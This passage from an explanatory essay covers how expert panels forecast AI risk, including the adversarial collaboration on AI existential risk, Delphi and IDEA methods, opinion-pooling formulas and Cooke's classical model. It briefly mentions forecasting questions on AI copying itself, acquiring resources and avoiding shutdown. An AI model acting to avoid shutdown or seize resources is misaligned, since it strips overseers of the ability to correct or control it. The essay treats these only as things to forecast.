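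A later project gave people much more time to learn each other's arguments. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

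The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence wasn't all due to the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

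The researchers found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which is evidence against the two groups having merely misunderstood each other. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' account of their opponents left out an important point, that human survival requires many things to go right.

The groups were much closer on some other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI would occur within a thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

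Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A simpler explanation for this, from one commenter, is that anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point to the record. Asking the two groups about unrelated subjects would help show whether they really differ in how much they trust long arguments.

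Opponents in other fields also rarely abandon their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Looking for evidence that would close the gap

Evidence can change everyone's credence without reducing their disagreement. Suppose one judge gives a claim 80% credence and another gives it 20%, and both think a new simulation has an even chance of success. They would move to 95% and 35% if it succeeds, and to 65% and 5% if it fails. Either way, each judge moves 15 points and they stay 60 points apart.

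Suppose that the first judge gives a different simulation a 90% chance of success and the second gives it 10%. Success would move their credences to 87% and 83%, and failure to 17% and 13%. Either way, the gap shrinks to four points. In general, two people who give a result the same probability should expect the gap between their credences to stay the same size on average, provided the result can't reverse which of them has the higher credence. An organiser should therefore look for tests whose results the judges predict differently.

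The participants in the adversarial collaboration spent much of their time looking for such evidence. They proposed questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. But the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 1.2 percentage points, from 22.7 to 21.5.

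The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about whether researchers could align AI, meaning make it pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Both groups found it very informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers may be reasonable if they would change their minds only in response to important new evidence, but it doesn't help a panel if everyone waits for someone else to do so first.

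Better questions might have closed more of the gap. A reader on the forum LessWrong told the Forecasting Research Institute that one criterion in the study seemed much harder for an AI to meet than the others listed with it. The institute has also looked for questions more systematically. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked each person which events would substantially change their estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

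The researchers scored each question by how much its answer would change a person's forecast on average, as a percentage of the change from learning for certain whether AI would cause extinction. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The best question overall, about large-scale deaths from AI followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.34%, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

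The study had only eight raters, who had to make many difficult forecasts quickly, but it suggests that asking experts what would change their minds is more useful than borrowing popular questions. The judges of the power-cut question could ask one another this in a single meeting. They would also likely have more useful evidence, since a simulation in early 2029 would teach them more about an AI system from 2028 than anyone could learn about extinction by 2100 from any event by 2030.

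### Letting experts discuss without making them agree

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts learn from each other without deferring to the most senior or confident person. It usually has four steps:

1. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons without names. The summary often includes the median and the spread.
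3. Each expert privately revises their answer.
4. The facilitator repeats the previous two steps until the answers stop changing much, then reports the median or another summary.

In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a certain amount. Their answers first ranged from 50 to 5,000 and finished between 167 and 360. Nobody could check the true number, so the trial could not show whether the method made the estimates more accurate as well as closer together.

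The IDEA protocol, which Mark Burgman and colleagues developed in Australia, puts more emphasis on discussion. Its name comes from its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.
2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names. The experts compare evidence, look for reasons why they might be wrong and clear up differences in how they read the question.
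3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately submits a revised answer. Nobody has to agree with the group.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the revised answers, usually by averaging them.

There is some evidence that these methods improve accuracy. In a 1999 review of experiments on Delphi, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that it was more accurate than a simple combination of independent answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. It was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in 2018 with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The second round improved both individual and group answers, partly because discussion had removed ambiguities in the questions.

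But seeing other people's answers can make a group agree without making it more accurate. In a 2011 study by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students in Switzerland answered factual questions several times. When the students could see each other's estimates, their answers moved closer together, but their collective error didn't improve. They saw only the numbers, not the reasons behind them, so they couldn't tell whether someone else knew something useful.

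The researchers could check all these answers except the bomb estimates. It is harder to know whether discussion helps on a question like the power cut. The clause in the previous section already has the judges answer alone, meet and answer again, much as IDEA does. It would be worth also requiring any judge whose credence moves by more than ten points to explain why. If they moved because of a document they had overlooked, the change is encouraging. If they moved only because most of the others disagreed, the panel has less independent information than its final credences suggest.

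### Should equally informed people move towards each other?

Philosophers disagree about how people should respond when an equally informed and competent peer reaches a different conclusion. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident, because neither has a good reason to think the other made the mistake. Adam Elga similarly argues that people should give a peer's judgement as much weight as their own.

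Thomas Kelly objects that the advice to compromise doesn't account for who reasoned well. If one person assessed the evidence correctly and the other didn't, the first has better grounds for their conclusion and may not need to change it as much. Critics also point out that the advice seems to undermine itself, because philosophers disagree about it and so its supporters should apparently become less confident in it.

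*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains Robert Aumann's mathematical result that if rational people start with identical assumptions, and their credences and rationality are common knowledge among them, their credences must be the same. Experts rarely start with identical assumptions, so the result doesn't show that the sceptics or the concerned group were irrational.

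It is also hard to say who counts as a peer on AI risk. Elga accepts that people who disagree about many connected issues may not regard each other as equally reliable. A superforecaster might think AI experts are poor at estimating probabilities, while an AI expert might think superforecasters don't understand the technology.

This dispute could decide a panel's verdict. In the earlier example, five judges put Yes at 55% and four put it at 5%, so Yes wins by one vote. If they all moved to the average, with no change in the evidence, each would report 33% and No would win unanimously.

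The rules should therefore tell judges when to change the credence they report. A sensible rule is to change it in response to new evidence or arguments, but not merely because another judge gave a different number. Judges can follow this rule even if they think disagreement alone is a reason to compromise. It leaves the organiser to decide how to combine the answers, and prevents some judges from compromising beforehand while others don't.

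### Whoever chooses the panel may choose the verdict

If large disagreements remain after discussion, the choice of judges matters a great deal. Asked whether the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 exceeds 5%, a panel of the tournament's typical AI experts would say Yes, while a panel of its typical superforecasters would say No.

The LEAP surveys show how large the differences among experts can be. Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the total variation in forecasts came from the average uncertainty individual experts expressed about their own answers, and 51% came from differences between experts' answers. For example, a quarter of the experts predicted that AI-discovered drugs would account for 10% or less of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter predicted 50% or more. Experts can also draw opposite conclusions from the same history. One saw nothing in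 the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress, while another called recent progress "qualitatively immense".

However, the gap between groups depends on the subject. Superforecasters and experts in LEAP gave statistically indistinguishable answers in 69% of the comparisons, so choosing one group over the other may matter less for ordinary questions about AI than for questions about extinction.

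Even when groups of judges differ, it is not always obvious how to correct a badly selected panel. Suppose the available judges are either worried or sceptical. Each worried judge has an 80% chance of voting Yes, each sceptical judge has a 20% chance, and they vote independently. A panel of six worried and three sceptical judges would reach a majority for Yes 78% of the time. With three worried and six sceptical judges, this would fall to 22%.

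The natural remedy is to balance the panel, but nine seats don't divide equally between two camps. The chance of Yes is 61% with five worried judges and four sceptics, and 39% with those numbers reversed. Equal numbers might also be misleading. If 95% of qualified people belong to one camp, giving the other camp half the seats greatly exaggerates its support.

It is also hard to know what to balance. Drawing judges from three professions may not balance their opinions, because LEAP's professions, as noted earlier, gave similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between them (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, against the 5% expected by chance. The academy that appoints the power-cut panel could ask everyone in its pool for forecasts on related questions, such as when an AI will complete certain simulated attacks, and publish the spread of answers before forecasting opens.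 It shouldn't ask about the power-cut question itself, because the judges might then feel committed to their earlier answers. Forecasters would then know which way the pool leaned, even though they couldn't predict which judges would be drawn.

Publishing each group's answer helps readers more than it helps forecasters. If the three grid engineers average 15% and the three specialists in AI attacks average 85%, readers will naturally ask whether the engineers know something about restoring power that the AI specialists have missed. But three people are too few to represent a profession, and a forecasting question still needs a single verdict. An organiser with a much larger panel could ask a separate question about each group's median, although forecasters would then be predicting opinions rather than what AI can do.

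The organiser could also declare the question unsettled if the judges are too divided. If panels split more often when the answer is Yes, annulling the question would distort forecasts, as described earlier. A better option is to make "Unsettled" a third possible answer, with a rule that everyone knows in advance. Forecasters could then give it a probability, and every forecast would be scored.

The rule shouldn't require too much agreement. Suppose a verdict of Yes or No requires seven of the nine votes, and each judge independently has a 60% chance of voting Yes. The question would be left unsettled 74% of the time, and forecasters would mostly be predicting whether the judges would agree. That might be acceptable for a question about extinction risk, where a narrow majority would reflect who was on the panel more than the risk itself. For the power-cut question, a simple majority still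 seems better, if the organiser has ruled out a misunderstanding about the wording and publishes the judges' starting assumptions with their final credences.

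## Combining disagreeing answers into one result

Suppose five judges decide the power-cut question, and their final credences in Yes are 2%, 5%, 10%, 70% and 90%. To get a single result, the organiser can count votes or combine the credences into one number with a fixed formula, a method statisticians call pooling. By the 1980s there were so many proposed formulas that Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, used a taxonomy to survey them. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, still found no obvious answer as to which formula to use.

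### Four results from the same five credences

- Majority vote gives No, because only two judges are above 50%.
- The median is the middle credence, which is 10%.
- The mean is (2 + 5 + 10 + 70 + 90) / 5 = 35.4%.
- The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each credence p into odds, p / (1 − p). The five odds are 0.020, 0.053, 0.111, 2.33 and 9. Their product is 0.0025, and the fifth root of that is 0.302. Turning these odds back into a probability gives 0.302 / 1.302 = 23.2%.

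With an odd number of judges, majority vote always matches a check of whether the median is above 50%.

A prediction market could use a pooled credence in two ways. It could resolve as Yes if the credence is above 50% and No otherwise, in which case a $1 Yes contract would pay nothing for this panel under any of the four rules. Or it could pay in proportion to the credence, so that the same contract would pay $0.10 under the median and $0.35 under the mean.

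Rules that agree on Yes or No can therefore give very different probabilities. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) illustrates this with two reports of 30% and 80%. Averaging them gives 55%, while multiplying their odds gives 63%.

The rule also affects what forecasters should report. Suppose a forecaster thinks the panel is equally likely to be the one above or the same panel with the judge at 10% replaced by one with a credence of 60%. If the payout can be a fraction, the best forecast under the Brier score is the forecaster's expected payout.

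| Rule | Payout with the 10% judge | Payout with the 60% judge | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | $0 | $1 | 50% |
| Median | $0.10 | $0.60 | 35% |
| Geometric mean of odds | $0.23 | $0.34 | 28% |
| Mean | $0.35 | $0.45 | 40% |

Replacing one judge changes the mean payout by ten cents and the majority-vote payout by a dollar. Under majority vote, a forecaster therefore has good reason to spend a lot of time studying whichever judge is likely to be in the middle.

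### The case for the mean

The mean is the simplest linear pool. A linear pool multiplies each judge's credence by a weight and adds up the results:

pooled credence = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights on the judges' answers cannot be negative and must sum to 1. Equal weights are the natural choice unless some judges have a better record on similar questions. In *The Opinion Pool*, Stone (1961) found that extra assumptions are needed even to guarantee that a decision based on the pool turns out at least as well as the worst member's decision.

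Dietrich and List describe a stronger argument, which rests on two conditions. The pooled probability of a claim may depend only on the judges' probabilities for that claim, and whenever the judges all hold the same opinions, the group must hold them too. In practice, the first condition stops an organiser from changing the result on one claim by adding other claims to the list. Mathematicians proved in the early 1980s that only linear pools meet both conditions when there are more than two possible states of the world. The power-cut question on its own has only two, Yes and No, and there the median and the geometric mean of odds also meet both conditions. The theorem applies once the panel also judges parts of the question, such as whether the system could get into the network.

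The mean also has a guarantee about accuracy. If y is the answer (1 or 0) and m is the mean credence, then:

average of (pᵢ − y)² = (m − y)² + average of (pᵢ − m)²

The left side is the judges' average Brier score. The first term on the right is the Brier score of the mean, and the second is the variance of the credences, which can't be negative. So the mean always scores at least as well as the judges do on average, and its advantage grows with their disagreement. If the true answer is No, the five judges average 0.263 and the mean scores 0.125. If it is Yes, they average 0.555 and the mean scores 0.417. An individual forecast can still beat the average, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out about repeated forecasts from an AI system. If the answer is No, the judge at 2% scores 0.0004, far better than the mean.

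Tammet and colleagues point out that averaging is exactly right when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. Suppose the three low judges assume that engineers could restore the grid by hand, and the two high judges assume that they couldn't. The first group averages 5.7% and the second 80%. Someone who gives the first assumption a 60% chance of being correct should put Yes at 0.6 × 5.7% + 0.4 × 80% = 35.4%, which is the mean of all five answers. But the 60% comes from the number of judges in each group, which may reflect only whom the organiser appointed.

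### Consistency when new evidence arrives

The geometric mean of odds is the equal-weight version of the logarithmic pool, which raises each judge's odds to the power of that judge's weight and multiplies the results:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

The main argument for this method is external Bayesianity, a property Albert Madansky proposed in 1964. If all the judges learn something new and agree on how strongly it supports Yes, the result should be the same whether they update their credences before pooling or the organiser updates the pooled number afterwards.

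If a developer releases a test report just after the five judges submit their credences, the result can depend on when the organiser averages them. Say all five judges think the report is four times as likely if the answer is Yes as if it is No. Each judge then multiplies their odds by four, and their credences become 8%, 17%, 31%, 90% and 97%, with a mean of 49%. If the organiser instead multiplies the odds of the old mean, 35.4%, by four, the result is 69%. With a 50% threshold, the verdict would therefore depend on whether the report arrived before or after the organiser averaged the credences. The logarithmic pool gives 55% both ways. Its weights sum to 1, so multiplying every judge's odds by four also multiplies the pooled odds by four.

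Dietrich and List warn that without this property, somebody could influence the result by choosing when to disclose information. That would be a serious problem for a panel that keeps a running estimate. It matters less for the power-cut panel. Its judges submit final credences after a fixed cut-off for evidence, so the organiser never needs to update the pooled number.

The logarithmic pool is also very sensitive to credences near 0% and 100%. If the most sceptical judge reports 0.02% instead of 2%, the mean falls only from 35.4% to 35.0%, while the logarithmic pool falls from 23% to 11%. That is desirable if the judge has found a decisive reason the attack would fail, since one chance in 5,000 is a much stronger claim than one in 50. But people are bad at telling such small probabilities apart, and an offhand choice of number shouldn't halve the result.

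*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on a discussion forum, describes someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The logarithmic pool gives 3.2% and the mean gives 5.5%. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, 5.5% is correct.

The choice can also depend on how accuracy is measured. Under the Brier score, the logarithmic pool has no guarantee like the mean's. If the true answer to the power-cut question is Yes, the pool scores 0.590, worse than the judges' average score of 0.555. Under the logarithmic score, the pool improves on the judges' average score by 0.47 whichever answer is true.

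### When experts hold separate evidence

Both pools give a result somewhere between the lowest and highest credence, which is sometimes too cautious. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) explains why with the example of a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody draws one at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. The combined answer is also 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but it is 4/5 if they watched different flips, because the coin has then landed heads twice. The organiser hears 2/3 from both forecasters in either case, so no formula that uses only those two numbers can be right in both cases.

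Forecasting researchers often deal with separate evidence by extremizing, which means moving the pooled number further from 50%. A common version multiplies the average of the log-odds by a factor γ:

pooled log-odds = γ × average of ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

With γ = 1, this is the logarithmic pool. With γ equal to the number of judges, it multiplies all their odds together. This is correct if the judges all started at 50%, each then saw independent evidence, and each interpreted it correctly. For the two coin-watchers, it gives odds of 2 × 2 = 4, or 4/5. If the judges instead share a starting credence π, the formula becomes:

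pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ × ((1 − π) / π)ⁿ⁻¹

The correction removes π from all but one of the judges' odds, so that it counts only once. The result depends so heavily on π that an organiser who doesn't know where the judges started could get almost any answer. For the five judges, the formula gives 0.25% if they all started at 50%, 39% if they started at 20%, and 94% if they started at 10%. In the last case, the judge at 10% has learned nothing on balance, and the two at 70% and 90% must have seen very strong evidence for Yes.

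Even a mild push can go in the wrong direction. Doubling the log-odds of the logarithmic pool moves it from 23% to 8%. But if everyone started with a credence of 10%, then 23% means that the evidence favoured Yes on balance, and the push should be upward, away from 10%. Doubling the distance from 10% in log-odds gives 45%.

If the judges share the same evidence, extremizing counts it several times. Suppose five judges read the same test report and each move from 50% to 70%. Multiplying their odds gives 98.6%, although there is only one report. Satopää and colleagues therefore recommend averaging for forecasters who work closely together, and methods that give more extreme results for those who study separate sources. The power-cut judges all share the same evidence, so the organiser should not extremize. Their professional experience will still differ, but they can explain it to one another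 when they meet.

Another reason for extremizing applies even when the judges share the same evidence. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* points out that random errors near the ends of the scale mostly pull the mean towards 50%. A judge who should report 98% can be too high by at most two points but too low by as many as 98. The median doesn't have this problem. The argument applies when most judges are close to the same end of the scale, and much less when three are near 0% and two are well above 50%.

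### Comparisons on forecasting data

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared ways of combining forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 questions about world politics. Extremized log-odds had the best Brier score, and the ordinary geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median.

Later comparisons are less clear. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, the average Brier score was 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Extremizing with γ = 2.5 barely changed the Brier score (0.131) but worsened the logarithmic score from 0.409 to 0.430. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved every rule by more than switching between rules did. In *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasters, combining the forecasts of three leading models scored 0.194 with the geometric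 mean of odds and 0.197 with the median, effectively a tie given the margin of error of about 0.024. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared only the mean and the median, using groups of 30 forecasts from forecasting tournaments. The median generally did better, which is consistent with its being less sensitive to outliers.

Weights can also be learned from earlier questions, as Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) did for pairs of AI forecasters in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. In 11 of 16 groups, they found a weighted average of two weaker forecasters that matched or beat the strongest. Adding more forecasters didn't consistently help.

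These results favour the geometric mean of odds a little on ordinary questions, but they are weak evidence about the power-cut question. The researchers could look up every answer and use past answers to choose γ or the weights, but a panel on unused capabilities has no past answers. A formula that is best on average across hundreds of questions also needn't be best for a panel as divided as this one, where the results range from 10% to 35%.

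### Judges who exaggerate

Suppose the judge at 90% thinks the others are dangerously complacent and reports 100%. The mean rises from 35.4% to 37.4%, while the median stays at 10%. If the market pays the mean and traders hold 100,000 Yes contracts, the exaggeration transfers $2,000 to them from the traders on the other side.

The logarithmic pool is worse than the mean in this respect. A credence of 100% means infinite odds, so a single judge who reports it makes the pooled result 100% whatever the others think (unless one of them reports 0%, which leaves the result undefined). The organiser could cap credences at 1% and 99%, but one judge moving from 90% to 99% would still raise the pooled result from 23% to 33%.

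*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) shows why the median resists exaggeration. It assumes that each voter has a favourite result and likes other results less the further they are from it on either side, which economists call single-peaked preferences. Under the median, such a voter can never gain by misreporting their favourite. The judge at 90% would like a result above 10%, but raising their report would not change the median, and lowering it could only reduce the median or leave it unchanged.

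Moulin also identified the other rules with this property. If a rule must treat all voters alike and never choose a result that everybody likes less than some alternative, it must take the median of the real votes together with a set of fixed extra votes, one fewer than there are voters. With five judges, an organiser could add extra votes at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% before anyone reports. The median of all nine numbers is then 40%, much closer to the mean than the plain median is, and the judge at 90% still gains nothing by reporting 100%. If all five judges agree, the extra votes don't change the result.

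The theorem shows only that judges will honestly report the result they want, which may differ from what they believe. A judge with a secret bet on Yes wants a result of 100% whatever the evidence. If the judge at 10% had such a bet and reported 100% instead, the median would rise from 10% to 70%, while the mean would rise by only 18 points, to 53.4%. Using the median therefore doesn't remove the need to ban judges from betting.

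Moulin's result also applies to choices along a single line. If the question has a third answer, such as "Unsettled", and the median is taken for each answer separately, the medians may not add up to 100%. Suppose three judges each give 80% to a different answer and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every answer is then 10%, and the medians add up to only 30%.

### When the parts get a majority and the whole doesn't

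An organiser might try to simplify a difficult question by splitting it into parts. Suppose three experts vote on whether an AI system could gain access to a grid's control network, and on whether it could keep the power off for a week once inside.

| Expert | Could gain access | Could keep the power off | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
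| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each part gets two votes out of three, but only one expert thinks the system could do both. The majority answers therefore contradict each other, even though each expert's own answers are consistent. The verdict is Yes if the organiser counts votes on each part and No if they count votes on the whole.

*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* shows that two conditions similar to those described earlier (judging each claim separately and respecting consensus) lead to linear pooling when the opinions are probabilities. But when the opinions are Yes-or-No judgements on connected claims, the same kinds of conditions allow only dictatorship, in which one person's opinions always prevail.

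Reporting credences removes the outright contradiction, but the organiser must still choose whether to average the experts' credences for both parts together or for each part separately. Suppose each expert replaces Yes with 90% and No with 10%, and thinks success at one part is independent of success at the other. Their credences that the system could do both are 81%, 9% and 9%, which average 33%. Averaging the credences for each part instead gives 63% and 63%, which multiply to 40%. The two methods differ because averaging doesn't preserve independence. Although all three experts think the parts are unrelated, the averaged probabilities imply that a system able to gain access has a 52% chance of being able to keep the power off, compared with 63% when it isn't known whether the system can gain access.

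*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2014) develops the approach of pooling opinions on basic claims first and letting the results constrain the rest. On the power-cut panel, malware specialists could then have more say on access and grid engineers more say on restoring the supply. But the power-cut question requires success in at least half of attempts, and a panel can easily lose that requirement when it divides the question. A system that gets in 60% of the time, and keeps the power off in 60% of those cases, passes a 50% test on each part but succeeds at the whole attack only 36% of the time.

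The organiser should therefore announce, before forecasting opens, whether the judges will decide the question as a whole or in parts and, if in parts, exactly how their answers will be combined. For the power-cut question, the judges should decide the question as a whole. They can still publish their estimates for each part, which would help readers see where the judges disagree.

### An average that describes nobody

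A mean of 35.4% doesn't match the view of any of the five judges, the nearest of whom answered 10%. The mean would be the same if all five had answered 35.4%, so readers can't tell from it whether the judges agreed. Nobody can defend the number publicly either, because no judge has reasons for believing it.

The mean does hide the split, but so do the median and a bare verdict of No. The panel's rules already address this by requiring the academy to publish every judge's credences. Another option is to keep a range or set of probabilities instead of a single number. The survey *Opinion Pooling* covers this approach. "Between 2% and 90%" accurately summarizes this panel's views, but it can't be used to settle a contract.

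The objection that nobody holds the pooled view is less damaging. Someone who has to act and can't tell which camp is right needs a number that reflects both views. Suppose a city is considering a defence that is worth its cost only if the chance that a capable system exists is above 20%. If the city relied on the median, it would reject the defence, even though two of the five people who studied the evidence think such a system probably exists. If it relied on the mean or the logarithmic pool, it would buy the defence. The mean is also certain to have a better Brier score than the average of the five judges' scores, because the judges disagree.

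But the mean could still be badly wrong. If the two judges who gave high credences had misread a table and the organiser knew it, including their credences in the average would only carry the mistake into the result. The organiser should therefore look for such errors before pooling.

### Paying out the credence

When a panel is divided, a market can pay out according to the pooled credence instead of resolving to Yes or No. Jacob Pfau's market on AI forecasters had a similar fallback, based on one person's credence. If five judges' credences averaged 0.354, each Yes contract would pay $0.354 and each No contract $0.646. A forecasting platform would use 0.354 as the outcome in the Brier score, in place of 0 or 1.

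Settling a question at the judges' mean probability, instead of rounding it to Yes or No, can bring the forecast closer to what readers want to know. Suppose a forecaster thinks the mean is equally likely to be 10% or 60%, and trusts it to be a fair reading of the evidence either way. The forecaster's own probability of Yes is then 35%. A contract that pays the mean is worth $0.35 to them, but one that pays $1 if the mean exceeds 50% is worth $0.50, which overstates the risk. If the forecaster were instead sure that the mean would be 35%, the second contract would be worth nothing, and its price would understate a substantial risk.

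Fractional payouts also reduce the penalty for being right when the panel is undecided. A forecaster who correctly believes that a capable system exists and reports 95% gets a Brier score of 0.90 after a verdict of No, but 0.36 if the platform uses the mean of 35.4%. A forecaster who wrongly reports 5% is penalized more, scoring 0.09 instead of almost zero.

The main disadvantage of paying the mean is that exaggeration nearly always has some effect. When a market resolves to Yes or No according to the mean, a judge who adds ten points changes the payout only if the mean is close to 50%, but can then change it by a full dollar per contract. When the market pays the mean, the same ten points from one of five judges change the payout by two cents. With nine judges who have no money on the answer, the effect falls to about one cent, which seems tolerable in exchange for removing the jump in payout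 at 50%.

On platforms that allow fractional payouts, the mean of the panel's nine final credences would be a better way to settle the power-cut question than a majority vote. A confirmed blackout before the deadline would still pay the full dollar. On platforms that can only settle a question as Yes or No, the panel should keep its majority vote and publish the mean beside it.

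## Testing whether a panel's verdicts deserve trust

Suppose the power-cut panel's nine credences average 35%. Nobody can look up the answer to judge whether that figure was reasonable, and the panel would have produced an average even if all nine judges had misunderstood the evidence. The organiser can, however, test the judges on similar questions whose answers can be checked, and find out whether a different panel would have reached the same verdict. Occasionally, a later event will also show that a panel was wrong.

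### Test questions with known answers

The organiser can ask the judges questions from their own field whose answers they don't know, but the organiser knows or will soon find out. Hanea and Nane call these seed questions in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (2021). In one of their examples, experts meet in November 2019 to estimate what share of Europe's children will be unvaccinated in 2030. They first estimate the share for 2015 to 2018, which the World Health Organization is due to publish that December.

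For the power-cut panel, AISI might supply unpublished test results, so the organiser could ask the judges how often a particular model reached the industrial controls in a simulated attack. An electricity company might supply repair times from outages that never made the news. Questions about published facts would be much less useful because they would mostly test the judges' memory.

Hanea and Nane advise asking seed questions in exactly the same format as the real question, because people who are good at one kind of estimate may be bad at another. The full power-cut question has a Yes-or-No answer, but that answer depends on a number, the success rate of the best AI system, which must be at least 50% for a Yes. The judges can estimate that rate in the same way as they answer the seed questions, and the organiser can work out each judge's credence from the estimate.

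### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method for scoring such estimates is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should have a 5% chance of falling below the low value, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the high one. The three values create four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

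The calibration score measures how well an expert's results match those percentages. If there are M seed questions, pₖ is the share of true answers that should fall in range k, and sₖ is the share that did, the organiser calculates:

D = 2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

D is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The organiser finds this probability using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

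An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful. The model therefore includes an information score, which is higher when an expert concentrates probability on fewer values:

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

Here rₖ is the fraction of the whole scale that range k covers, and the organiser averages I over all the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information, but anyone whose calibration is below a chosen cutoff gets no weight.

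Suppose three judges, Asha, Ben and Carla, each answer ten seed questions about percentages. Asha's answers are about as informative as 30, 50 and 70, Ben's as 40, 50 and 60, and Carla's as 45, 50 and 55. The cutoff is 0.05.

| Judge | True answers in each range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| Ben | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
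| Carla | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

For Asha, D = 20 × (2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)) = 0.89, and a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly 83% of the time. Carla was far too confident. The truth fell outside the range between her low and high values on six of the ten questions, when it should have done so on about one.

The judges then estimate the success rate of the best system from 2028. Asha says 5%, 30% and 80%, Ben says 2%, 10% and 40%, and Carla says 70%, 80% and 90%. The model spreads probability evenly within each range, so their credences that the rate is at least 50% are 32%, 4% and 96%. The simple average is 44%, and the weighted average is 18%.

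Ten questions are too few to support fine distinctions between judges. Hanea and Nane warn against concluding that a judge who scores 0.83 is much better calibrated than one who scores 0.39, and treat any score above about 0.05 as acceptable. They recommend at least 15 seed questions. The model has a version for yes-or-no questions, but it needs many more seed questions and few people have used it.

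### Evidence for and against the weights

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the weights on 33 professional studies, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. They calculated the weights from 80% of a study's seed questions and scored the weighted answers on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible 80/20 split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two were equally good. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42.

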